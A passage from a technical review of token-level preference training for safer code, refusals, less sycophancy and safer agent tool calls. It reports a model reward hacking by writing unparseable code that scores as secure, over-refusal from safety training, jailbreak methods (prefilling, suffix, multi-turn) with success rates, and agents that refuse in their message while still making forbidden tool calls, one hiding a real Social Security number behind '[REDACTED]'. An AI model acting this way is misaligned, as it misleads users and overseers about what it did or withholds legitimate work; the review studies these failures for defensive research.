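The quality of the pairs mattered about as much as the choice of loss. StarCoder2 trained with LPO on GPT-4o's unrevised fixes wrote insecure programs 30.7 per cent of the time, nearly as often as when trained with SimPO on the revised ones. Three rounds of revision gave slightly worse results than one, because GPT-4o began to add unnecessary safeguards.

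A mask also can't correct a flaw that appears in both the safe and unsafe versions of a program. Hard-coded passwords remained common after LPO, and Hasan and colleagues trace them to the training data. If both versions contain the same password, it lies outside the masks, and the supervised term trains the model to write it.

### Secure code that doesn't work

Without the supervised term, only 8.0 per cent of StarCoder2's programs were insecure, fewer than with full LPO. But pass@1 fell to 27.4, below the 33.2 measured before any training. Hasan and colleagues call this reward hacking, scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The model tended to write incoherent or unparseable code, and analyzers don't find weaknesses in code they can't analyze.

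The term fits loosely, since no analyzer scores the model during LPO training. A simpler explanation is that the masked loss is computed on each changed token only after correct code from the training pair. The loss does not preserve the model's ability to write that surrounding code itself, so this ability can decline as the shared weights change, even while the loss improves.

The security score can hide this damage because it excludes programs that the analyzers can't parse and counts a useless program as secure if it has no known weakness. Hasan and colleagues don't report how many of each model's outputs couldn't be parsed, so the 8.0 and 11.4 per cent may describe quite different sets of programs. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) gives an example from another method, PromSec, which produced code that passed static analysis but didn't work because it treated a web request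 as a dictionary.

Even the 38.9 for full LPO needs some caution. The security benchmark prompts end with a heading for security thoughts, while the ordinary coding prompts lead directly to the program, so the two scores describe the model in different modes. This may explain why, when Hasan and colleagues removed the written explanations from training in an ablation, insecurity barely changed, at 12.2 per cent, but pass@1 fell to 18.8. Without the explanations, the model had no separate mode for security, so the training may have affected all its code.

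HumanEvalX is also a weak test of locality. A developer may have good reason to write `verify=False`, such as when testing against a local server with a self-signed certificate. None of the benchmarks checks whether the model will still write it on request.

### Several changes in one ablation

Hasan and colleagues conclude that localization helps substantially because StarCoder2's insecurity was 11.4 per cent with it and 32.0 per cent without it. But their run without localization used SimPO, which differs from LPO in more than the mask.

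| StarCoder2 version | Insecurity | pass@1 | Mask | Supervised term | $\beta$ and $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LPO | 11.4 | 38.9 | yes | yes | 10 and 5.4 |
| Without localization | 32.0 | 38.3 | no | no | 2 and 0.5 |
| Without regularization | 8.0 | 27.4 | yes | no | 2 and 0.5 |

The supervised term applies only to tokens that the mask excludes from the preference loss. Removing the mask therefore removes the supervised term too, because the preference loss then covers every token.

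The constants also change how strongly the loss pushes on each token and how far apart the scores must be before the push weakens. Apart from the division by length, the push on a token is $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\Delta)$. When $\Delta$ is zero, this is 10.0 with LPO's settings and 1.2 with SimPO's, so LPO's push starts about eight times as strong, although an optimizer that rescales gradients would cancel part of the difference. The push falls to half its maximum when the length-normalized scores differ by 0.54 for LPO and by 0.25 for SimPO. The learning rates may differ too, because Hasan and colleagues used rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for preference training and found that LPO needed a higher one.

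The last two rows of the table make a better comparison because they share $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and neither has the supervised term. Adding the mask cut insecurity from 32.0 to 8.0 per cent, which suggests that the mask itself has a large effect. But it also lowered pass@1 by 10.9 points, so the mask alone made the edit stronger but not more local. The supervised term seems to have preserved ordinary coding.

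Even in this comparison, the mask changes how soon the loss saturates. Any token that differs in probability between the two programs can contribute to the gap of 0.25 without the mask, but only marked tokens count with it, and the loss still divides by the full length. In an insecure program with the average share of marked tokens, their typical probability would have to fall to about 20 per cent to reach that gap, even if the model were already certain of every secure token. With LPO's own settings, it would have to fall to about 3 per cent.

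SimPO achieved surprisingly little on matched pairs, where most of the training signal should already fall on the code that differs. The secure programs average 20.4 lines and the insecure ones 17.8, so SimPO's length normalization slightly lowers the probability of everything the two share, including the security explanation. This side effect, which LPO's mask removes, may explain the weak result. Another possibility is that the SimPO run trained too weakly, since its results are almost identical to those of the supervised stage.

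To separate these explanations, one could run SimPO with LPO's constants and learning rate and add a supervised loss on the secure program. If the result were close to 11.4 per cent, the mask would account for little of the gain. A second control could mark the same number of tokens at random.

### Masks for ordinary bugs

Work on ordinary bugs gives some of the missing evidence. In *IterPref*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model debug its own programs until they passed their tests, then paired each final version with an earlier version that failed. They ran DPO on 59,302 such pairs, applying a mask only to the failed program and keeping every token of the correct one in the loss.

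Plain DPO on the same pairs lowered CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat's average score over several coding benchmarks from 49.3 to 47.0, while the masked version raised it to 52.5. But as with cDPO, weakening the penalty on only one side leaves the shared tokens with a net upward push, which acts much like supervised training.

This push seems to account for most of the gain. On four tests of basic coding, the model averaged 77.7 before training, 80.8 after supervised training on the correct programs and 82.2 with the mask. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 63.6, 80.4 and 81.9, and its masked training included an added supervised loss.

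Wu and colleagues also widened the mask by one or two lines on each side of the change, and CodeQwen's average fell from 82.2 to 76.4. This is better evidence that precise masking matters than LPO's ablation, because the method and data stayed the same and only the edges of the mask moved. When they masked both programs and trained only on the differences, the model lost its basic ability to write code, which matches LPO's result without the supervised term.

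Learned masks did less well. The method in *SparsePO* (2024) learns which tokens to weight, but it scored lower than plain DPO on HumanEval with StarCoder-1B. The paper suggests that many tokens in code must be right at once, which leaves few that can safely be ignored.

### Dense DPO for image descriptions

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, took a gentler approach that gives corrected text extra weight and keeps the rest in the loss. They asked people to correct errors in a model's descriptions of images, such as objects that weren't there. The 1,400 corrected answers had an average of 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. In their dense DPO, the score of a response is

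$$s(y)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in U}\log\pi(y_t)+5\sum_{t\in C}\log\pi(y_t)\Big],\qquad N=|U|+5|C|$$

where $C$ contains the corrected tokens and $U$ the unchanged ones. This score replaces the log-probability of the response in the DPO loss, for both the policy and the reference model.

People then checked the model's answers to 146 prompts for hallucinations, meaning statements that don't match the image.

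| Model | Any hallucination (%) | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Supervised training on image questions | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Plain DPO on the corrections | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Dense DPO on the corrections | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The two-point advantage over plain DPO is a difference of three answers out of 146. Dense DPO made fewer errors about positions but more about numbers. On a second benchmark with 96 questions, the rates were 52.1 and 54.2 per cent, a difference of two answers. On the 146 prompts, supervised training on image questions accounts for half of the total fall in hallucinations, and plain DPO on the corrections accounts for most of the rest. The extra weight had little detectable effect in these tests.

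The comparison also reflects a difference in scale, because Dense DPO divides by $N$, which makes the gap between two responses much smaller. With their $\beta$ of 0.5, plain DPO reaches a 90 per cent preference when the log-ratios differ by 4.4 in total. Dense DPO would need a weighted average difference of 4.4 per token, so its loss rarely saturates.

Fu and colleagues later reused this weighting in CHiP, where it had a larger effect. That effect may not come from the emphasis on corrected segments, because their ablation removed an entire second DPO loss along with the weighting.

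### Tests and successors in secure code

Quan, Li and colleagues ran an outside test of DiSCo in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026). They used three other benchmarks, where higher scores are better, to compare models before and after DiSCo training. CWEval counts a program only if it is both secure and correct.

| Model | CWEval, C and C++ | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
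|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 21.2 → 15.4 | 73.4 → 76.4 | 60.9 → 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.9 → 23.1 | 75.9 → 80.0 | 61.9 → 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25.0 → 21.2 | 57.4 → 84.0 | 57.9 → 57.4 |

Security improved on CodeLMSec, but on CWEval every model wrote fewer programs that were both secure and correct. The test is harsh because DiSCo contains only Python, while Quan and colleagues focus on C and C++. They also don't say whether their DiSCo baseline includes LPO. Still, the CWEval losses show why the same programs should be tested for both security and correctness.

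Quan and colleagues' own method, SRCode, uses reinforcement learning. A larger teacher model marks the tokens that make a program secure, and each of these gets a reward of 0.2. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, SRCode spreads the penalty evenly over the whole program. Quan and colleagues argue that a vulnerability often consists of something missing, such as a bounds check, so there is no single token to penalize. LPO's masks have the same problem when a fix only adds code.

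SRCode raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's CWEval score from 28.9 to 38.5. The model scored 30.8 without the token-level rewards, but that version also lacked the teacher's judgement of whether the program was vulnerable. A fairer control would have kept that judgement and spread the positive reward evenly too.

Other recent methods don't rely on difference masks. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) uses supervised training on synthetic examples and produced more secure code than SafeCoder. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) makes preserving the original model's working code an explicit goal alongside security. *DeepGuard* (2026) gives tokens fixed scores based on statistics. Most are close to neutral, and `subprocess` is favoured over `os`. These scores take little compute, but `os` gets the same score whether its use is dangerous or harmless.

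Outside evaluations of the older methods are mostly discouraging. *ASTRA* (2025) reran SafeCoder, a DPO version of SafeCoder, and another DPO-based method on difficult programming tasks, and none reduced vulnerable code enough. He and Vechev had found SVEN fully secure under small changes to one database prompt, but *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* reports severe losses under minor changes for SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. SafeCoder's security fell by 8.4 per cent when only a comment in the prompt changed. None of these later studies repeats LPO's mask ablation with matched settings.

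## Refusals and harmful text

A security fix leaves most of a program unchanged, so comparing the two versions shows which tokens to train on. Harmful text rarely has such a close counterpart. The safe response to a request for dangerous instructions is usually a refusal, which shares almost no tokens with the answer it replaces, so a mask like LPO's would leave out very little. Training on harmful text therefore needs another way to choose which tokens to favour.

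Most papers measure success by the share of harmful requests a model resists. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so this score is little evidence of precision unless the paper also tests for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Several of the papers on token-level training do not test for it.

### Recovering from a harmful start

Refusal training often affects only the first few words of an answer. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies those words, and the model tends to carry on from the harmful start. Zhao and colleagues address this with Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), which trains a model to refuse even when its answer has already begun badly:

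$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=-\log\pi(y_w\mid x,\,y_{l,<k})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(y_l)$$

Here $y_w$ is a refusal and $y_l$ a harmful answer. The first term is ordinary supervised training on the refusal, placed after the opening tokens of the harmful answer. The cut-off $k$ is random, so the model sees harmful beginnings of different lengths. The second term is the NPO penalty, which lowers the probability of the harmful answer independently of the refusal. Unlike in DPO, the push toward the refusal doesn't fade once the refusal is ahead of the harmful answer, because the two terms are separate.

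The weighted version, W-DOOR, multiplies the loss on each refusal token by

$$a_t=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_{w,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t})}\right)^{1/5}$$

where $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ is a frozen model already trained with DPO. If the reference model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.02 after a harmful start and the DPO model gives it 0.64, the 32-fold increase becomes a weight of 2. A word that the DPO model makes half as likely gets a weight of 0.87. The weights are therefore fairly mild, and they apply only to the refusal. The penalty on the harmful answer has no such weights, so W-DOOR strengthens certain words of refusal without localizing the penalty.

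The training set contained only 400 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and 400 ordinary instructions. A jailbroken copy of the model wrote the harmful answers, the original model wrote the refusals, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. Supervised training on the ordinary instructions made up 80 per cent of the total loss, to preserve general ability.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The attack columns give the share of attacks that succeeded. Suffix attacks add text found by automated search to the end of a harmful prompt. Multi-turn attacks build up to a harmful request over a conversation.

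| Method | Prefilled answers | First suffix attack | Second suffix attack | Multi-turn | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.547 | 0.307 | 0.198 | 0.521 | 0.409 |
| Supervised refusals | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.511 | 0.396 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.521 | 0.456 |
| DOOR | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.489 | 0.407 |
| W-DOOR | 0.034 | 0.093 | 0.088 | 0.447 | 0.440 |

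Supervised training on refusals that follow a harmful start provides most of the protection against prefilling. The NPO penalty lowers the attack success rate from 0.071 to 0.055, and the token weights lower it further to 0.034. The weights make no difference to one suffix attack and very little to the other. In multi-turn attacks, the improvement for Llama is only four of 94 conversations, but it is larger for Gemma-2-2B, where the success rate falls from 0.525 to 0.347.

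### More refusals, but perhaps the right ones

XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, and unsafe prompts for comparison. W-DOOR's refusal rate was 0.440, against 0.407 for DOOR, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a rise in over-refusal. They suggest that some of the randomly chosen beginnings were too short to be harmful, so the model learned to switch to a refusal after harmless text.

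The numbers are doubtful, though. The paper describes the test set as 350 safe prompts, but several of the printed rates, including 0.407, do not correspond to a whole number of refusals out of 350. All of them correspond to a whole number out of 450, the size of the complete XSTest set, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If the rates cover the complete set, a perfect model would refuse only the unsafe prompts and score 0.444, and W-DOOR's 15 additional refusals could all be correct. This would also explain why the original Llama model appears to refuse 41 per cent of harmless prompts. DOOR and W-DOOR also have the same rates on Gemma as on Llama, which may be a copying error.

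W-DOOR might still affect the harmful answer indirectly. Zhao and colleagues found that it lowered the probability of harmful text at later positions more than the other methods did. Refusals often discuss the same subject safely. For example, a refusal to explain how to make explosives might recommend a chemistry course. Training on the whole refusal raises the probability of words it shares with the harmful answer, which works against the penalty. Smaller weights on those words would reduce the conflict. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it separately.

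On harmful prompts, where a larger change is wanted, W-DOOR also moved the model further from its original predictions than DOOR or DPO did. General ability declined only slightly. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, was 0.577 for the original Llama model, 0.565 after DOOR and 0.573 after W-DOOR.

DOOR is a good baseline for testing whether the weights help, because it uses the same kinds of training data and the same penalty. But the comparison can't show whether it matters which words the weights emphasize, since they could also help by changing the balance between the refusal, the penalty and the ordinary instructions. Shuffling the weights within each refusal would separate these effects. Zhao and colleagues tried other exponents, a jailbroken model in place of the reference model, and a different weighting function, and found that robustness was not sensitive to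 the choice, so the exact weights may matter little.

### A risk score that measures change

TLRS-DPO, which Ji and Wan published in November 2026, does aim an extra penalty at single tokens of the rejected response. It needs no second model besides the usual reference. Let $\rho_t$ be the token log-ratio at position $t$ of the rejected response. The token's risk score is

$$r_t=g(\rho_t)$$

where $g$ is a function that never gives a negative result. Ji and Wan suggest either ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or softplus, a smooth alternative that is always positive. A high score means that the policy has become more likely than the reference model to write a token in a response that people rejected.

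The method then selects tokens with unusually high scores. With $m$ for the median score in the response, the threshold is

$$c=m+\kappa\,\operatorname{median}_t|r_t-m|$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The second part measures how widely the scores are spread, in a way that a few extreme values can't distort. If $\Omega$ is the set of tokens with scores of at least $c$, the full loss is

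$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\frac{\alpha_k}{|\Omega|}\sum_{t\in\Omega}r_t$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on single tokens, and $\alpha_k$ rises during training so that the model learns the broad preference before this penalty reaches full strength.

The score measures how much a token's probability has changed, but dangerous behavior usually exists before training starts. If `/home/ana` is as likely under the policy as under the reference model, every token in it has a log-ratio of zero and a ReLU score of zero. The score also has an upper limit that falls as the token's starting probability rises, so the penalty can least affect the tokens the original model was most likely to write. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can reach a score of 4.6, while one that starts at 0.99 can only reach about 0.01.

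The threshold may also fail during training. DPO lowers the probabilities of rejected tokens, so most log-ratios in the rejected response may soon be negative. With a ReLU score, more than half the scores are then zero, so the median, spread and threshold are also zero and every token meets the threshold.

Suppose Ana's agent is partway through training, and other updates have made the tool name slightly more likely as a side effect. The table shows five tokens from the rejected call.

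| Token | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | ReLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_path` | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| `home` | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Second slash | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0 |
| `ana` | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Closing brackets | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0 |

The threshold selects all five tokens, but only `delete_path` has a score above zero, so the whole extra penalty falls on the tool name. `home` gets none, although it is the most dangerous token in the call and the agent still writes it one time in five. Softplus would avoid the zero threshold, but it ranks the tokens in the same order, so `home` would have the lowest score of the five and fall below the threshold.

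The penalty could still be useful. A preference loss can improve even while the rejected response becomes more likely, and TLRS-DPO penalizes any rejected token that gains probability. That would help prevent training from creating new dangerous behaviors, but removing existing ones still depends on the ordinary DPO loss.

### Safety results for the risk score

Despite these problems, TLRS-DPO did well in Ji and Wan's tests. Llama-Guard classified 86.8 per cent of its answers as safe, compared with 83.6 per cent for T-REG, 82.9 for TIS-DPO, 80.5 for SePO and 76.2 for DPO. Ji and Wan mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct in their experiments, but they don't state in the safety table which model produced these figures.

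No experiment tested for over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from refusing more often. Blanket refusal is less likely because a separate reward model's score for the answers also rose, from 0.41 to 0.54. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a better test.

The closest thing to a matched baseline is an ablation on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human safety preferences. Accuracy was 64.8 per cent with DPO, 66.5 with a version of TLRS-DPO without token scoring, and 73.1 with the full method. If the version without scoring spread the same penalty evenly over the response, token choice would account for 6.6 of the 8.3 points gained. But Ji and Wan describe that version only as a return to averaging over the sequence, so it is unclear whether the penalty kept its overall strength.

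They also report that the average risk score fell from 0.47 to 0.31. This is weak evidence that the responses became safer, because the loss directly minimizes that score. Their three visual examples are more informative. In one, the high scores fall on unhealthy or unsafe advice while the surrounding words score low. As with the examples from T-REG and TI-DPO, though, three cases are too few to show how often the high scores fall on the right words.

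### Comparing ways to select 2 per cent of tokens

A better-controlled test of token choice comes from a different kind of training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, use self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has extra information. The student writes an answer to a harmful request. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, reads the same answer with a hidden note that the request is harmful and must be refused. At selected positions, training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's:

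$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t\in K}\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the set of selected positions and $s_t$ is the text up to position $t$. This isn't a form of DPO, because there are no preference pairs, but the problem of choosing tokens is much the same.

EOPSA chooses positions by comparing the teacher's and student's top-ranked tokens. It keeps a position if the teacher's token signals a change of direction, such as "But", where the student's continues the response, or if either token is a word about risk, such as "illegal". It also keeps positions where the student's token continues the task and the teacher's begins to assess it, such as "make" for the student and "check" for the teacher. Another language model produced the word lists by sorting examples from a separate set of harmful prompts.

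In the selection test, Liu and colleagues kept the data, the loss and the 128-token limit on answers the same, and trained on about 2 per cent of positions, or only two or three in a full-length answer. The scores are percentages of harmful requests that the model resisted, except in the last column, which averages a mathematics test and a coding test.

| Positions selected | Average safety | WildJailbreak | StrongReject | Reasoning |
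|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 80.36 | 70.00 | 92.33 | 61.33 |
| Largest KL divergence | 85.27 | 77.60 | 93.93 | 61.63 |
| EOPSA's word rule | 90.02 | 87.20 | 92.01 | 62.77 |

The word rule did 4.75 points better than choosing the positions with the largest KL divergence between the two models, and 9.66 points better than choosing positions at random. The hidden note also changes the teacher's style, and many of the large divergences are about wording rather than safety. But on StrongReject, one of the four safety tests, the word rule came last by a small margin.

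This result makes TLRS-DPO's score look less promising, although the two signals differ. EOPSA's teacher has information that the request is harmful, so its disagreements with the student at least partly reflect safety. The reference model in TLRS-DPO has no such information, and its disagreements with the policy reflect only what training has changed so far.

The test comes close to isolating the effect of token choice, but the two methods also differ in which answers they train on. Random selection takes 2 per cent of the tokens in every answer, whereas the word rule takes none from an answer that contains none of its word changes. A random control that selected the same number of positions in each answer as the word rule would remove this difference.

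### Safety gains from ordinary words

Another of Liu and colleagues' experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on one category of token at a time, and its results complicate the picture.

| Category used for training | Tokens per answer | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 54.41 |
| Function words and punctuation | 1.79 | 75.63 |
| Turns such as "But" | 0.33 | 77.97 |
| Positions where both models rank the same token first | 115.17 | 79.27 |
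| Words about risk | 1.14 | 83.94 |
| Shifts from doing to assessing | 0.45 | 89.32 |

Training only on tokens such as commas and articles raised the safety score by 21 points, even though those tokens can't be what makes an answer dangerous. The teacher's hidden note affects its predictions at every position, and all the predictions share the same weights, so imitating the teacher on any token may pull the whole model toward refusal. Training on shifts from doing to assessing did far better with a quarter as many tokens, so the choice of tokens does matter. Training on turns such as "But" did slightly worse overall than training on positions where the models had the same top token, though it used far fewer tokens.

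Liu and colleagues also checked the word rule against three human annotators on 600 positions. The rule matched the majority's judgment of whether a position was relevant to safety in 95.1 per cent of cases. This supports how the rule sorts words, but the annotators judged categories of meaning, not whether a different token would have led to a safe answer.

The selection test doesn't measure over-refusal. The main experiments do, by comparing full EOPSA with distillation on every token.

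| Model | Safety, every token | Safety, EOPSA | False refusals, every token | False refusals, EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.48 | 91.15 | 6.80 | 6.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.18 | 98.08 | 4.02 | 6.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.63 | 96.14 | 5.40 | 14.60 |

The more selective training also produced more false refusals in two of the three models, and the rate nearly tripled in the DeepSeek model. EOPSA also limits the length of the training answers, so token selection may not be the only cause. Still, training on 2 per cent of the tokens does not guarantee a narrow change in behaviour. If most of the selected tokens push toward refusal, the model may learn to refuse more.

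The word rule would also miss the mistake in Ana's delete command. Changing `home` to `tmp` involves none of the listed words, so the rule would mask the path.

### TIS-DPO's large safety gains

*TIS-DPO* reports the largest safety gains for a token-weighted form of DPO. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that Llama-Guard classified as safe, for DPO and for TIS-DPO with each of its three kinds of contrasting models.

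| Model and training data | DPO | Opposite prompts | Supervised | DPO-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.4 | 75.9 | 89.6 | 96.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B, HH | 56.7 | 55.9 | 81.4 | 92.6 |
| Mistral-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.2 | 80.1 | 93.6 | 98.7 |
| Mistral-7B, HH | 63.3 | 61.8 | 81.4 | 92.6 |

With DPO-trained contrasting models, the gain over DPO ranges from 17.5 to 35.9 points. Some of the scores look odd because they repeat. The last two for HH are identical for LLaMA2 and Mistral, and LLaMA2's scores with opposite prompts match those of TDPO on both datasets. A few may be copying errors, but the advantage of the trained contrasts is too consistent to be the result of such errors.

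Ji and Wan found a much smaller advantage, with TIS-DPO 6.7 points ahead of DPO. They used newer models that had already been trained to follow instructions, so there may have been less to gain. Their version may also have used less suitable settings.

Helpfulness didn't fall in the original tests, which used Alpaca, a set of general instructions. With DPO-trained contrasts, a reward model's helpfulness score for LLaMA2 rose from 7.9 to 8.0 after training on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 8.4 to 9.2 after training on HH. But most Alpaca instructions look nothing like a harmful request, so a model that refused every question containing the word "kill" could still score well.

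The earlier comparison with equal weights showed that LLaMA2's gain came from the weights, but not whether it matters which tokens get which weights. Because the clipping limits allow much larger weights on chosen tokens than on rejected ones, the weights may favour the chosen response as a whole. That would act like an added supervised loss, which Razin and colleagues found could prevent a fall in refusals. A control could test this by giving every chosen token the average chosen weight and every rejected token the average rejected weight. If safety fell back to about 75 per cent, its level with equal weights, the gain would have to come from how the weights are distributed among the tokens within each response.

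Alignment-Weighted DPO uses coarser weights, one for a response's reasoning and one for its final answer. This could help when a model reasons safely and then gives a dangerous answer, or the reverse. In Ana's case, it could separate the explanation from the tool call, but not the path from the tool name. Because all the tokens in each part share a weight, even comparing it with equal weighting would show only which part matters more.

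### Sycophancy in nearly matched responses

Some harmful text does have a close safe counterpart. *TD-DPO* deals with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user, in Chinese-language therapy dialogues for autistic children. If a child says apples are blue, a therapist should ask again or offer help. A sycophantic model praises the answer, which could reinforce the mistake.

The correction can be small, so the training pairs resemble Ana's. The researchers had a therapy model respond to children's wrong or evasive answers. GPT-4.1 then corrected the sycophantic responses with as few changes as possible and wrote sycophantic versions of the sound ones. After an expert removed unsuitable examples, 912 training pairs and 182 test cases remained.

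The harm is spread across more of the text than in a file path. GPT-4o marked the smallest sycophantic part of each of 503 responses, and that part covered 43 per cent of the characters on average. The chosen and rejected training responses were only 37 per cent similar by edit distance, because an evasive answer often requires the therapist to return to a different topic.

TD-DPO compares the chosen and rejected responses and changes token weights only in the rejected one. Its edited tokens get a weight of 2 and its shared tokens 0.5, while every chosen token keeps a weight of 1. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4.1 judged 92.31 per cent of responses free of sycophancy after TD-DPO, compared with 86.81 per cent after DPO on the same pairs, a difference of ten test cases. A human expert found a difference of nine, and DeepSeek-V4 found only three. For the other two models, GPT-4.1 found larger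 gains of about 10 percentage points.

The ablations suggest that better targeting is only part of the explanation. The table also lists the net coefficient of a token in a shared beginning, calculated from the weights. A positive coefficient means that training makes the shared text more likely.

| Weights applied to | Net coefficient of a shared token | Free of sycophancy (%) | Tokens per response |
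|---|---|---|---|
| Neither response (DPO) | 0 | 86.81 | 17.76 |
| Rejected response only (TD-DPO) | +0.5 | 92.31 | 7.75 |
| Both responses | 0 | 90.11 | 11.00 |
| Chosen response only | −0.5 | 80.77 | 17.16 |
| Both, with shared tokens masked | 0 | 87.91 | 9.32 |

All three weighted versions give edited tokens four times the weight of shared tokens on the side they change, but their results depend on the coefficient of the shared tokens. The method did best when the objective pushed the probability of shared tokens up and worst when it pushed it down. The same side effect occurs in cDPO and IterPref, where weakening the penalty on one side works much like supervised training.

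Comparing the versions with a coefficient of zero gives a fairer estimate of how much the emphasis on edited tokens helps. Weighting both responses beat DPO by six test cases, and masking the shared tokens beat it by two. So emphasis on the edits may explain two to six cases of TD-DPO's ten-case advantage over DPO, and the upward push on shared text may explain the rest. None of the versions applies the same weights to randomly chosen tokens, which would test the effect of this emphasis more directly. The researchers chose the weights of 2 and 0.5 from a grid of settings scored by the rate of non-sycophantic responses, which may favour TD-DPO slightly.

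The weights clearly reduced the damage to other behaviour. DPO nearly doubled the average response length, from 9.54 tokens after supervised training to 17.76, and made repetition more common. It had lowered the probability of the end-of-response marker, just as it can lower the probability of the closing bracket in a delete call. The chosen training responses were also about a quarter longer than the rejected ones, which could have taught the model to keep writing. TD-DPO kept the end marker's probability close to its level after supervised training.

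These data also provide a direct test of ConfPO's assumption that low-probability tokens are the important ones. The edited tokens did have a lower average probability than the shared ones, at 0.39 against 0.61. But ConfPO's selection matched the edited tokens only slightly better than a random selection of the same size, with an F1 score of 0.63 against 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. A tenth of the sycophantic words had a probability above 0.93, so ConfPO's mask would leave them out.

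A model that always disagreed with the child would do well on the sycophancy test, since every child's answer in it is wrong or evasive. The researchers therefore also trained and tested the methods on a dataset where the user's suggestion is sometimes right. TD-DPO's accuracy there was 73.46 per cent, only 2.7 points above DPO's 70.76, while ConfPO's was 71.15. This experiment comes closer to testing locality than the others on harmful text, because a model loses accuracy if it disagrees with a user who is right.

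## Tool calls and agent plans

An agent can refuse a request in its message to the user and still carry it out through a tool, so training that reduces harmful text may not reduce harmful tool calls. Several groups have trained agents directly on tool calls and plans. Training on pairs of safe and unsafe actions from the same situation has made plans safer. Penalizing only the wrong part of a tool call is the approach closest to what Ana needs, but it left an agent less able to do legitimate work.

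### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models available in February 2026. Each model acted as an assistant in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, with four or five simulated tools per field. In each field, seven scenarios involved requests for something forbidden, such as patient records from a clinical trial, and two involved requests for permitted data. In each run, the system prompt was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. With further variations and repeats, this gave 17,420 usable runs.

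A run is call-safe if the model attempts no forbidden call. An attempt counts even if a filter would have blocked it. A "gap" is a run in which the model attempts a forbidden call but its final message refuses and reveals no personal data. The table shows percentages of runs with forbidden requests.

| Model | Call-safe, neutral prompt | Call-safe, safety prompt | Gap, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
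| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 4 |

Even with the safety prompt, there were 219 gaps. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but still attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they seem. Cartagena and Teixeira judge refusal by the last message, after all tool calls, so a model could fetch a record and then refuse to share it because of what it contains. In a real system, the forbidden access would still have happened.

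Claude leads mostly because it uses tools less. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74 per cent of runs. Among runs with at least one call, only 11 to 24 per cent were call-safe, depending on the model. Any safety training that makes an agent more passive would therefore improve its score on this test, just as refusing every request improves a model's score on tests for harmful text.

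In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that returns sensitive data counts as forbidden. Only the pharmaceutical and infrastructure tests inspect the arguments, for example to distinguish `patient_records` from `adverse_events_summary`. Omitting an argument can also be dangerous. In one infrastructure run, DeepSeek was asked only to check a logging setting, but it made a second `read_config` call without naming a setting, which returned the whole configuration. A penalty on dangerous tokens would not have prevented this, because the call contained none.

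GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while putting the real Social Security number in a tool's arguments, so a test of its messages alone would have missed the problem. The study involved no training, so it can't show which objective would fix the problem.

### Calls that differ by a few tokens

The most direct way to train on tool calls is to pair a correct call with a copy that contains a small error. Cui and colleagues had a language model introduce errors into correct calls from a public dataset, following a checklist of eight error types. In one pair, the user asks for the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The rejected response is the same as the chosen one except that it also passes `"n": 4` to the area tool.

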